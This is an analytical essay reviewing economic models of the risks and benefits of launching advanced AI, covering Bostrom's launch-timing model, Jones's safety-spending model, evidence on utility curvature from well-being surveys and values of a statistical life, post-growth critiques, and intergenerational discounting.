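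Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Replying to a related objection on the forum, Bostrom said that a patient can use an analysis of an operation's risks and still make the final decision. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but unlike a patient, who can refuse the operation, someone who objects to a launch faces the same danger as everybody else.

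The benefits are also largely assumed. Even if superintelligence could stop ageing, the treatment might not reach everyone. If only one person in ten received it and the others still had 40 years to live, the 97% cutoff would fall to 77%. If one in a hundred received it, the cutoff would be 25%, and most of the people facing the danger would gain nothing.

People might also learn to stop ageing without superintelligence. The cutoff falls to 61% if that would take 40 years, and to 38% if it would take 20. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer delay. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to about six if the death rate fell to its new low level as soon as the system was ready. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and his main results assume that it won't happen.

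Failure might not kill everyone, and Bostrom argues that this could make a higher chance of failure tolerable. But survivors who lived under a hostile AI, or under a dictator who controlled an AI, might be worse off than if they had died.

### What living people should pay for safety

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that people will develop advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. The baseline case counts only people now alive. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, an American should pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones says people could justify spending 5% to 10% of their income each year to avoid the danger if it comes within 10 to 20 years. By comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the COVID pandemic, which had a death rate of only about 0.3%.

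These figures are for removing the whole risk. How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a number of years, after which they face the danger once. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η · δ · V

Here η (eta) is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With consumption of $56,000 a year, $10 million is worth about 180 years. Jones first tries cautious figures of 0.01 for η and 1% for the risk. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of GDP on reducing the risk.

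Jones's full baseline case has a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Curvature is 2, and the discount rate is about 1% a year. He finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety each year for those ten years. If the value of a life is $5 million instead of $10 million, the figure falls to 8.3%.

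Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran ten million simulations with different ones. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable part from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. He then repeated the exercise, first with some weight on future generations and then with risks of up to 10%:

| Result | People now alive only | Some weight on future generations | Risk of up to 10% |
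|---|---|---|---|
| Average best spending, share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs in which people should spend at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| Runs in which people should spend nothing | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |

People should spend nothing on reducing the risk when it is very small or when money does little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline case, this happens if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective.

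However, the spending figures in this draft, dated January 2025, are too high given the value Jones puts on safety. In the baseline case, ten years of spending lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. At $100,000 per percentage point, that reduction is worth about $33,000 to each person, but it costs each person about $88,000 in lost consumption. The error arises because people pay for ten years, but the model compares the value of their lives with a single year's consumption. If both covered ten years, the right amount to spend in the baseline case would be zero. The simulations have the same problem.

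The argument still works if the danger is greater. With the units corrected, spending 8.3% of GDP a year is right for a 5% risk, and 15.8% is right for a 10% risk. The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites has these two risks as its median estimates. At a 1% risk, people should spend about 2% of GDP a year if safety work is so effective that a year's GDP would remove 99% of the removable risk instead of half.

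When Jones adds one future generation the size of today's population, and values each life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, the best level of spending in his baseline case rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. With the units corrected, it rises from zero to about 5%, so at a 1% risk, counting a single later generation can decide whether any spending is worthwhile.

### Why governments may not need longtermism

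In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply similar reasoning to public policy. As Jones describes their argument, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify spending large amounts to reduce existential risk even if it gives no weight to future generations. A government can therefore support such spending without accepting longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority.

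If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about $3.4 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States. A programme that achieved this for $400 billion would easily pass a normal cost-benefit test, while one that cost $5 trillion would fail unless the government also counted foreigners or future generations. The cheapest and most effective measures can therefore be justified without longtermism, but the case for going further may depend on it.

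Even if only people now alive count, national governments may spend too little on reducing AI risk. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so an American government that counts only its own citizens ignores most of the lives it would save. Every other government has the same reason to let someone else pay. AI companies have a similar incentive, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the company.

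### Choosing a date and paying for safety

Bostrom's and Jones's conclusions can both be right, because they concern different decisions. Bostrom's planner chooses when to launch AI but can't change how quickly safety research reduces the risk, while Jones's knows when the danger will come and can pay to reduce it.

Faster safety research would let Bostrom's planner launch AI sooner and at lower risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the planner waits 9.4 years and launches at a risk of 19%. If more money could make the risk fall by 50% a year, the planner would wait 3.9 years and launch at a risk of about 3%. On Bostrom's assumptions, a person's chance of living until the launch and surviving it would rise from 64% to 88%. People who are impatient for the benefits of AI therefore have a strong reason to fund safety research.

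The longer lives that Bostrom hopes for also make safety more valuable. Jones bases his $10 million value of a life on about 40 remaining years and tries values only up to $15 million. At Bostrom's discount rate of 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 1.8 times as much as one of 40 years, or 3.6 times as much if life is also twice as good. Someone who expects that future should pay more to avoid losing it than Jones's model suggests.

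Bostrom's and Jones's planners are most likely to conflict over the years before a capable system exists. Bostrom's planner would often hurry through them, because Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress to come afterwards, while Jones's would use them to fund safety work. If that work can be effective before the system is ready, hurrying gives up some of the safety the work could have produced. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole should, so better safety techniques may lead them to launch sooner.

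## Whether more output still makes rich societies better off

How much risk to accept for an AI that mainly brings wealth depends on how much comfortable people would gain from becoming richer. In Jones's models, that gain depends on γ, the curvature of the utility function. The planner accepts large risks for growth if γ is 1 and much smaller ones if it is 2. Economists have tried to estimate γ by asking people how their lives are going and by studying what they pay to reduce their risk of dying.

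### Income and reported well-being

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out a paradox in American surveys. Rich Americans reported being happier than poor Americans, but the country had not become happier since the 1940s, even though it had grown much richer. One explanation is that people judge their incomes by comparing them with their neighbours'. If they judge them only in this way, people would not become happier if AI raised everyone's income at once.

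Betsey Stevenson's *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* (2025) describes her research with Justin Wolfers on income and well-being. In 2008 they found that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, by a similar amount whether they compared people within a country, different countries, or the same countries over time. If only people's income rank within their own country mattered, rich countries would be no happier than poor ones. In 2013 they looked for an income above which more money stops helping and didn't find one. In Gallup polls from 2019 to 2021, the correlation between a country's average life satisfaction and the logarithm of its GDP per person was still about 0.8.

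On this pattern, going from $10,000 to $20,000 a year brings the same gain as going from $100,000 to $200,000. An extra dollar therefore does a tenth as much for someone who is ten times richer.

Easterlin replied that happiness and income rise and fall together over a few years, but that countries with faster long-run growth don't become happier faster. The United States still fits his paradox fairly well. Since the early 1990s, the share of Americans who call themselves very happy has fallen, and the share who say they are "not too happy" has grown. Stevenson suggests that this is partly because most of the new income went to people who were already rich, and partly because Americans have become lonelier. They spent 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 20 minutes in 2020.

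She says that income raises well-being if everything else stays the same. But if growth makes people lonelier, for instance by giving them more to do alone, then holding loneliness constant overstates how much growth benefits them.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether everyday happiness keeps rising with income. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, using yes-or-no questions about the previous day, reported in 2010 that Americans' happiness rises with income but levels off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, used more than a million reports in which Americans rated how they felt at the time on a continuous scale. In these reports, happiness rose with the logarithm of income as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

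Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the newer data together, with Barbara Mellers as a third party. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), they found that happiness does level off as income rises, but only among the least happy 20% of people. For them it stops rising at about $100,000, according to Knowledge at Wharton, while for the happiest group it rises faster above that income. The yes-or-no questions had hidden this because they couldn't separate fairly happy people from very happy ones, and once most people answer yes, the average has little room to rise.

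Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, and cheerful people may simply earn more. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, Ioana Marinescu notes that extra income doesn't necessarily improve well-being in the long run, citing a randomised trial of a guaranteed income by Sarah Miller and colleagues (2024). The people in that trial had low incomes, so if well-being rises with the logarithm of income, they should have gained more from each dollar than almost anyone.

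### Reading survey answers as utility

If a person's answer to a survey directly measures her utility, an answer that rises with log c gives u(c) = ū + log c, up to a choice of units. This is the utility function with γ = 1, and it has no ceiling. The better evidence supports this function, which makes it harder to use research on happiness to argue for caution about AI. The belief that happiness stops rising at $75,000 would have supported a ceiling on utility, which limits how much risk is worth taking for wealth.

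Even a small departure from the logarithm would change this a great deal, though. In *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008), Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell estimated γ from several large surveys of life satisfaction and got about 1.26. At that value, each doubling of consumption adds 16% less than the one before. That decline would be easy to miss in survey data, but it puts a ceiling on utility. In Jones's formula, with no change in lifespans, the planner would then accept a risk of up to 31% for infinite consumption, compared with any risk short of certainty at γ = 1.

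Surveys also don't establish how good being alive is compared with being dead, because most surveys of life satisfaction don't include a question about which rating would be as bad as being dead. Suppose an average American rates her life at 7 out of 10, and each doubling of income adds half a point. A year of life is then worth about 9.7 times a year's consumption if a rating of 0 is as bad as being dead, but only 5.5 times if a rating of 3 is. Jones's figure of six times would imply a rating of about 2.7.

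### What a ten-point scale can show

In the same example, the American would reach 10 out of 10 after her income doubled six times, to 64 times today's level. At 10% growth, this would take about 42 years. Her answers could not rise any further, even if her life kept improving, because the questionnaire stops at 10.

With γ = 1, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, Jones's planner runs the AI until people are 55 times as rich, which would put this American at 9.9. The planner's decision is therefore right only if the logarithmic pattern holds across almost the whole upper part of the scale, but hardly any country's average has gone beyond 8.

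A more general problem is that people have to turn their well-being into a number, and nobody knows how they do it. The same answers could come from people whose utility does have a ceiling. Take γ = 2, so that u = 7 − 1/c, and suppose that people report

S = −log(7 − u)

Since 7 − u equals 1/c, their answers will rise exactly with log c. But they would have to exaggerate their gains more and more as they approached the ceiling. Doubling consumption from today's level raises utility by 0.5, and doubling it from ten times today's level raises utility by 0.05, yet these people would report the two gains as equal.

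It seems more likely that people answering on a scale with a fixed top leave less room between one good life and a slightly better one. If so, true well-being rises faster than their answers do, and γ is below 1. That wouldn't be an economist's first guess, but it is mathematically possible.

People may also raise their standards over time. Someone who rates her life at 7 today might have rated the same life at 9 in 1974, when she had seen less of what money can buy. This would make the long-run figures that Easterlin relies on understate the benefits of growth, but it would not affect comparisons between people who answer in the same year.

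Today's rich are an imperfect guide to a world where everyone is rich. Part of what they buy is other people's time, which AI might supply to everyone, and part is the status of having more than others, which no technology can give to everyone at once.

### What people pay for safety as they get richer

Spending on safety offers a test that doesn't depend on survey scales. If a person has L years left, the value of her statistical life is

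V = L · u(c)/u′(c)

To see how V changes as she gets richer, take logarithms and differentiate with respect to log c. The elasticity, meaning the percentage by which V rises when her consumption rises by 1%, is then

c·u′(c)/u(c) − c·u″(c)/u′(c) = 1/v(c) + γ

As a person's consumption rises, she places a higher dollar value on her life for two reasons. Each year of life contains more utility, which adds 1/v(c) to the elasticity of that value with respect to consumption. She also gives up less utility with each dollar she spends on safety, which adds γ. With v(c) at 6, the elasticity is about 1.2 if γ is 1 and about 2.2 if γ is 2.

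These predictions differ enough to test. If a country's consumption triples to today's American level, the value of a statistical life there should rise 3.7-fold with γ = 1 and 13.5-fold with γ = 2.

Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, collected 953 estimates from 68 studies of how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. They compared estimates within each study and corrected for researchers' tendency to publish only plausible-looking results. The income elasticity of the value of a statistical life was between 0.5 and 0.7 in the United States and just above 1.0 elsewhere. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used surveys of what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, and found an elasticity of about 0.55 in affluent countries and 1.0 in poorer ones.

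Higher figures come from following workers' incomes over time. Viscusi and Masterman report that Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn (2004) got 1.5 to 1.7 this way. Subtracting 1/6 from each elasticity gives the γ that it implies when a year of life is worth six years' consumption:

| Evidence | Elasticity | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|
| American wages (Viscusi and Masterman) | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Wages in other countries (Viscusi and Masterman) | just above 1.0 | just above 0.8 |
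| Stated preferences, affluent countries (Masterman and Viscusi) | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| Stated preferences, poorer countries (Masterman and Viscusi) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Changes over time (Costa and Kahn) | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.3 to 1.5 |

None of these estimates supports a γ of 2, and most are too low even for a γ of 1. Taken at face value, they imply a planner who would gamble almost everything if the potential growth were high enough.

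There are reasons to doubt these estimates. A worker's income in one year is a poor measure of what she can afford over her life, and this error lowers the estimated elasticity. Viscusi and Masterman also warn that researchers outside the United States tend to judge their results by American ones, which would make poor countries' values too high and the elasticity too low. AI would make whole societies richer over time, so Costa and Kahn's method is closer to this case. But other things change over time too. If people live longer as they get richer, for example, L rises along with consumption, and the estimate of γ includes some of the effect of L.

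Americans spent about 5% of GDP on health care in 1960 and spend more than 17% today. We would expect this rise if γ is well above 1, because people who have enough goods want more years in which to enjoy them. In their 2007 paper on health spending, Hall and Jones projected that the best share of GDP to spend on health would probably exceed 30% by the middle of the century. The rise fits their model, but higher prices, more generous insurance and new treatments worth buying could also explain much of it.

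Estimates of γ based on choices about money vary more widely. In *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion*, Raj Chetty (2006) inferred γ from how people change their working hours when their pay changes, and concluded that a value above 2 is hard to reconcile with this behavior. Studies of how readily people put off spending when interest rates rise often imply a γ of about 2. The standard model can explain why shares have earned so much more than government bonds only if γ is 10 or more, which most economists take as a sign that the model is flawed.

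Evidence from people's choices about safety is the most relevant to the planner's decision, because those choices also involve giving up consumption to stay alive. This evidence implies a γ between 0.3 and 1.5, below the value of 2 that Jones uses most often.

### A curvature that changes with income

A single γ may not fit people at every income. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, found that with γ = 2, the standard formula gives life a negative value in 84 of 101 countries in 1960. To avoid this, they tried a version in which γ rises with consumption:

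γ(c) = 2c^0.6

This makes γ equal to 2 for an average American in 2006 and about 0.5 for someone who consumes a tenth as much. They used it to describe the past, but if it also held in the future, γ would be about 8 at ten times American consumption, and further wealth would be worth almost nothing. In a world that would otherwise never grow, infinite consumption would justify an extinction risk of about 11%, compared with 17% if γ stayed at 2 and life had the same value today.

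But the evidence on safety gives this version little support. The version predicts that the elasticity rises with consumption, from 1.3 for someone with a tenth of American consumption to 2.2 for an American, whereas Viscusi and Masterman found lower elasticities in richer populations in both of their studies.

### Welfare measures that include being alive

Jones and Klenow's welfare measure, which puts France close to the United States, grew by an average of 3.1% a year between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, while income grew by 2.1%. Longer lives added more than a percentage point a year to welfare growth almost everywhere except in sub-Saharan Africa. In the developing countries studied, shorter lives lowered welfare by 15% to 50%.

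Adhami and colleagues go further and count the number of people as well. They multiply population by the utility of an average person, and then express growth in that total as if it were growth in consumption:

welfare growth = v(c) · population growth + growth in consumption per person

They assume γ = 1 and set v at 4.87 for the United States in 2006, using Jones's method with a $7.4 million value of a statistical life. A 1% rise in population therefore counts for as much as a rise of nearly 5% in everyone's consumption. Across the 101 countries, welfare grew by 6.2% a year between 1960 and 2019, and consumption per person by 2.1%. Their yearly averages for five countries are:

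| Country | Growth in consumption per person | Population growth | Value of a year of life, v | Welfare growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1.8% | 2.1% | 3.4 | 8.6% |
| United States | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.4 | 6.5% |
| Japan | 3.2% | 0.5% | 3.8 | 4.9% |
| Ethiopia | 2.5% | 2.7% | 0.7 | 4.4% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 0.2% | 4.0 | 3.7% |

Consumption per person rose sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, but Mexico's population tripled while Japan's grew by 30%. By the same method, world consumption per person has risen 20-fold since 1500 and welfare about 3,700-fold.

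Whether this is progress depends on whether one accepts the total view of population. In the 2010s Japanese consumption per person grew by 0.4% a year and the population shrank by about 0.15%, so welfare fell by 0.3% a year on Adhami and colleagues' measure. Someone who shares Narveson's neutrality about creating happy people would say that Japan had become better off, because the average person was getting slightly richer. Adhami and colleagues don't claim that the total view is right, and they present their figures as a measurement, not as advice about birth rates.

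They also estimate the value of an extra person from what living people pay to avoid dying. A woman of 40 has children, friends and plans to lose, so she may value each remaining year more than a year is worth to someone who would otherwise never have existed. They point out that she could also value it less, because health gets worse with age.

These measures can't settle the dispute over curvature, because calculating them requires assuming a value for γ, which sets the curvature. Population-weighted average welfare growth is 5.9% a year if γ = 1, 4.5% if γ rises with income, and 15.8% if γ = 2/3.

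### The post-growth case against more output

If extra output did little for people in rich countries, there would be less reason to take any risk for it. O'Neill and colleagues write in the tradition of post-growth economics, which opposes GDP growth as a goal for wealthy nations. They argue that more income does not significantly improve well-being once people's needs are met, that economic activity remains closely tied to energy and material use, and that growth in rich countries is slowing anyway.

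Instead of maximising output, they propose "satisficing", or meeting several needs at once without pushing any single goal to an extreme. A society would aim for enough health, education, equality and so on, while staying within environmental limits. The economist Kate Raworth draws this idea as a doughnut, with unmet needs in the hole and ecological damage outside the ring. They think an AI told to get everyone into the doughnut would be less likely to treat people as raw material than one told to maximise GDP.

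Their policies include caps on the energy that data centres use, non-profit ownership of AI companies, guaranteed jobs, and a preference for AI tools over systems that make decisions on people's behalf. They expect more efficient technology to do little for the environment without such caps, because people tend to respond to lower costs by producing and consuming more.

Surveys are evidence against the claim that income stops mattering. If life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income at about the same rate in rich and poor countries, a 10% raise helps an American about as much as it helps an Indian. But the same pattern strongly supports another part of the post-growth case, that a given sum does more good for poorer people. An extra $1,000 a year doubles the income of someone who lives on $1,000 and adds less than 2% to an income of $60,000, so it does about 42 times as much good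 for the poorer person.

How people share the gains therefore matters a great deal. Suppose AI triples total income in a society where the richest tenth start with 30% of it. If utility is logarithmic, average utility rises by 1.1 when everyone's income triples, but by only 0.2 when the richest tenth take all the new income. Jones's models assume the first case. Stevenson points to Britain between 1760 and 1840, when output per head grew but real wages hardly rose. As a result, many workers lived their whole lives without benefiting much from industrialisation.

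### Work and meaning

Income is also a poor guide to whether people find their lives meaningful. In a Gallup poll covering 132 countries, people in poor nations were more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Stevenson explains that Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this difference disappears after accounting for religion. In Japanese data, *ikigai*, a sense of what makes life worth living, is weakly linked to higher income and more strongly linked to volunteering and community life. Stevenson concludes that money does little to make life meaningful, though it doesn't make life less so.

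AI might take away work while it raises incomes. O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations and found that the jobs rated easiest to automate in 2013 were the less satisfying ones. In estimates from 2023, that pattern had weakened or reversed, and the jobs at risk now include teaching and therapy. Marinescu adds that losing a job raises a person's risk of death, which is hard to explain if work is only a burden people accept in exchange for pay.

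Stevenson compares the possible loss of paid work with the arrival of household appliances. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners at first raised standards of cleanliness instead of freeing women's time, and American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. Many felt housework had lost its point. Most didn't want to go back to washing by hand, and over the following decades they found other roles, including paid jobs. Her example suggests that people can adapt, but that it may take a generation. But the women could move into paid work, which might not be available to people whom AI has replaced.

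If AI doubled a teacher's income but ended her career, a planner who counted her loss of purpose would see less benefit from the AI than one who counted only her consumption, and would therefore accept less risk to get it.

### Poor countries and medical progress

O'Neill and colleagues limit their case against growth to wealthy nations, so they can agree that poor countries need more output. But growth in poor countries is hard to separate from growth in rich ones. Chinese consumption per person rose about ninefold between 1960 and 2019, largely because China adopted technology developed elsewhere and sold goods to richer countries. Redistribution could in principle help the poor a great deal without growth in rich countries, but those countries give well under 1% of their income in aid.

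Medicine makes it harder still to say that rich societies have enough. O'Neill and colleagues accept that AI could greatly improve health, and they support AI that helps scientists without acting on its own, citing AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Even with such tools, research, trials and treatment use resources, and a society that gave up growth would have to take more of them from other uses.

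The curvature of the utility function, γ, matters less here than in the rest of the dispute. For an American with 40 years left, Jones's utility function makes a doubling of consumption worth about 4.6 extra years of life if γ is 1, and about 3.3 years if γ is 2. In both cases, a treatment that gave her five more healthy years would be worth more to her than doubling her consumption. Someone who accepts the post-growth view of consumption therefore has even more reason to want medical research to continue.

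## How far future well-being should be discounted

Many of the benefits of AI, whether new wealth or new medicines, would reach people decades from now. A planner has to decide how much weight to give to those later years. Economists usually start from a formula that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out in 1928:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the consumption discount rate, and ρ is pure time preference, the discount on well-being itself. The second term accounts for people getting richer. If consumption grows at rate g, an extra unit of goods does less good later than now, and the curvature, γ, determines how much less.

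The rule follows from the utility function. An extra unit of goods in year t adds e^(−ρt) · u′(c_t) to welfare, where u′(c) = c^(−γ). If consumption grows at a rate of g a year, this amount shrinks at a rate of ρ + γg a year.

### Goods and years of life

Suppose ρ is 1% and γ is 2. The consumption discount rate is then 5% if the economy grows by 2% a year, and 21% if AI raises growth to 10%. Over 30 years, the difference is very large for goods, but there is none for well-being:

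| | 2% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption discount rate | 5% | 21% |
| Weight on a unit of goods in 30 years | 22% | 0.2% |
| Weight on a unit of well-being in 30 years | 74% | 74% |

With 10% annual growth, goods received in 30 years are nearly worthless today because the people who receive them will already have 20 times as much as people have now. But a year of life matters for the well-being in it, and faster growth doesn't reduce the weight that well-being should get. A planner who discounted lives at 21% a year would count 545 deaths 30 years from now as equal to one death today.

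A government that values lives in dollars can easily undervalue future lives by discounting what a year of life is worth today. In Jones's calibration, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, or $240,000, which falls to about $440 when discounted at 21% for 30 years. The planner should first estimate what people will pay for a year of life once they are 20 times as rich, and then discount that amount. With γ = 2, they would pay about $112 million, because extra money would matter so little to them. Discounted at the same rate for 30 years, that comes to $206,000, only 14% less than a year of life is worth today.

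The rate for goods also depends on who receives them. If all the gains from AI go to other people, a farmer whose income stays the same has a g of zero, so the planner should discount her extra goods at only 1%. In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (2018), Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern call it a serious misunderstanding to speak of "the discount rate" as if there were only one. They point out that the rate could be negative if climate change made future people very poor. An AI disaster that left survivors poor would have the same effect.

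The Ramsey rule is also meant for small changes. In *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?*, Cowen argues that the wealth term suits only very small changes in a person's wealth. For a 20-fold rise in consumption, a planner therefore has to compare total utility with and without the AI, as Jones does.

### The case against pure time preference

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that a person's happiness has the same worth, from an impartial view, whenever that person lives. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. The economist Roy Harrod called pure time preference a polite expression for rapacity.

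These remarks rest on the principle that moral judgements can treat people differently only for relevant reasons. Being richer is a relevant reason to get less help, but being born later isn't. Chichilnisky and colleagues calculate that, at a discount rate of 2%, a life that starts 35 years from now counts for half as much as an identical life that starts today, which they see as discrimination by date of birth.

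Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, criticised the way most economists discount the later benefits of large public projects. He compared discounting for time with discounting for distance. Nobody thinks an injury matters less for every yard between the victim and the person who caused it. Later effects are often harder to predict, and later people may be richer, but a planner can allow for both without giving anyone's well-being less weight.

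Even a low discount rate has strange results over long periods. In an example from the philosopher Toby Ord, a rate of 1% a year would make one day of Tutankhamun's life worth more than the entire lives of everyone alive today.

Some public policy already seems to assume a discount rate near zero. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, Arrow (1995) notes that rules on nuclear waste require a very low chance of a leak over the next 10,000 years. Such rules would make little sense under even modest discounting, which would give almost no weight to deaths more than a few hundred years away.

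### Sacrifice, special duties and observed behaviour

The economist Kenneth Arrow found the argument for treating all generations equally reasonable, but thought equal treatment would require too much sacrifice from people alive today. If infinitely many generations follow and all count equally, almost any sacrifice is worthwhile for an investment that gives each of them a small benefit, because the benefits together outweigh the sacrifice.

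In a more realistic model, every generation can invest. Ramsey showed that without pure time preference, society should save a share 1/γ of its income, or two-thirds if γ = 1.5. Arrow called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain" and tentatively settled on a rate of pure time preference (ρ) of about 1%.

But a rate of 1% hardly solves the problem. In the same model, if investments return α a year, the best savings rate with pure time preference is

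s = (1/γ) · (1 − ρ/α)

With a 5% return, discounting future well-being at a rate (ρ) of 1% a year lowers the optimal savings rate only from 67% to 53%. Lowering it to 20% would take a ρ of 3.5%. These savings rates may be too high because the model assumes that returns never fall however much people invest, and that later generations get richer only if earlier ones save. If new inventions will make later generations richer anyway, people today have less reason to save for them.

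Arrow's other argument is that people have special duties to themselves and those close to them. He quotes the first-century rabbi Hillel: "If I am not for myself, then who is for me?" On this view, a generation may give its own well-being extra weight while giving all later generations the same, lower weight. Arrow cites a survey in which people gave benefits in 100 years only slightly more weight than benefits in 200 years.

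Discounting all later generations once, by the same amount, gives the far future much more weight than discounting at a constant yearly rate. If every later generation counts for half, well-being a thousand years away has a weight of 50%, compared with about 0.005% under a pure time preference of 1% a year. Arrow treats saving as a game in which each generation favours itself in turn, and the outcome resembles constant discounting even though no generation discounts the future that way. This may predict how much people will save, but it is no reason to care less about people in the year 3000 than about people in the year 2900.

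Moral philosophers broadly agree that pure time preference should be zero. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests they may have neglected special duties. Most people think parents may favour their own children, and perhaps each generation may favour its closer descendants over more distant ones. One of Parfit's objections is that such favouritism gives no reason to discount grave harms. A father may buy his daughter a bicycle before giving money to strangers, but he may not poison a stranger to get her one. So special duties could excuse people from making distant descendants richer, but they are a weak excuse for leaving those descendants under a hostile AI. Whether extinction harms the people it prevents from existing is a separate question.

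William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, prefers to base discount rates on how people save and invest. If money could earn 5% elsewhere, a public project that returns 2% leaves future people with less than they could have had. The economist Nicholas Stern, who led a 2006 review of climate change for the British government, started from ethics and gave future people almost as much weight as people alive today. His approach led to a consumption discount rate of 1.4%, compared with 4.5% for Nordhaus's. Preventing a million dollars of damage a century from now is worth about $250,000 today at Stern's rate and about $11,000 at Nordhaus's.

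Different kinds of observed behaviour suggest different rates, though. Arrow reports that the US government used corporate returns to set the rate that public investments had to earn, which was 10% for 20 years and then 7%. Treasury bills, which carry almost no risk, returned an average of 1% after inflation between 1889 and 1978.

Market rates also can't show how much of r is pure time preference. If people discount goods at 5% while the economy grows by 2%, ρ could be 1% and γ 2, or ρ could be 3% and γ 1. Which pair is right may not matter for ordinary projects, but it matters a great deal for AI. Jones's planner would refuse a 15% risk of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth with the first pair, and would accept any risk short of certainty with the second.

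Chichilnisky and colleagues add that people's impatience about their own lives is weak evidence of how much others matter. Discounting has another problem when the danger is extinction. An investment fund can compensate future people for a flooded coast or a smaller forest, so it makes sense to compare the cost of preventing such damage with what the fund would earn. That comparison doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate.

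### The chance that nobody will be alive

A planner who gives everyone equal weight still has a reason to discount future well-being, because humanity may go extinct. If the yearly risk of extinction is h, the chance that anyone is alive after t years is e^(−ht). Stern's review set ρ, the discount rate on well-being, at 0.1% a year for this reason alone. At that rate, well-being a century from now gets 90% of the weight of well-being today, and well-being a thousand years from now gets 37%.

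Chichilnisky and colleagues call this the "extinction discounting rule", and they use it to answer an argument, which Arrow took from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, that generations cannot all be treated equally. Koopmans proved that a ranking of endless futures must give some extra weight to earlier generations if it responds to every generation's gains and never jumps because of a tiny change. But if humanity will eventually die out, the expected number of people may be finite. If there is also a limit to how good or bad a life can be, a planner can add up everyone's expected well-being with equal weights. This does not address the separate objection about excessive saving.

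Discounting for extinction risk and discounting for impatience have the same mathematical form, but a planner should treat them differently because people can change the risk of extinction. If they cut the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.01%, the weight on well-being a thousand years from now rises from 37% to 90%. A planner who mistook the 0.1% for impatience would miss that benefit.

The planner also has to avoid counting the same danger twice. If δ already includes the one-time risk from deploying AI, the discount rate should include only other dangers. If the AI would create a new danger every year, the planner should discount the future with AI more heavily than the future without it.

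### What economists and philosophers recommend

In a survey conducted mostly in 2014, *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) asked experts who had published on discounting which rates they favored. The 180 who gave a figure for pure time preference disagreed widely. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1%, and the highest was 8%. The experts agreed more about the overall discount rate for public projects. The median was 2%, and more than three-quarters found a 2% rate acceptable.

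Most experts didn't get their overall discount rate from the simple Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues applied the rule to each expert's own answers, the median rate was 3%. Many experts said other factors also matter, including uncertainty about growth and the growing scarcity of natural goods.

Uncertainty about how AI will affect growth can greatly change the discount rate for goods. Suppose there is a 50% chance that consumption grows by 10% a year and a 50% chance that it doesn't grow at all. Average growth is 5%, so with ρ = 1% and γ = 2 the simple rule gives a rate of 11%. But extra goods would be far more useful if consumption didn't grow. Allowing for this lowers the rate over 30 years to 3.3%, so goods set aside for the future could still be valuable.

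The experts' median growth forecast for the next century or more was 1.6% a year, and the highest was 5%, so they weren't thinking about explosive growth. If growth reached 10%, their median values of 0.5% for ρ and 1 for γ would give a consumption discount rate of 10.5%.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) later put the same questions to philosophers in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, and found a median pure time preference of 0.075%. Only 14 philosophers answered the question about time preference, and many were uncomfortable with reducing the issue to a few numbers. Their median γ was 1.25, compared with 1 for economists, which helps explain why both groups supported an overall rate of about 2%.

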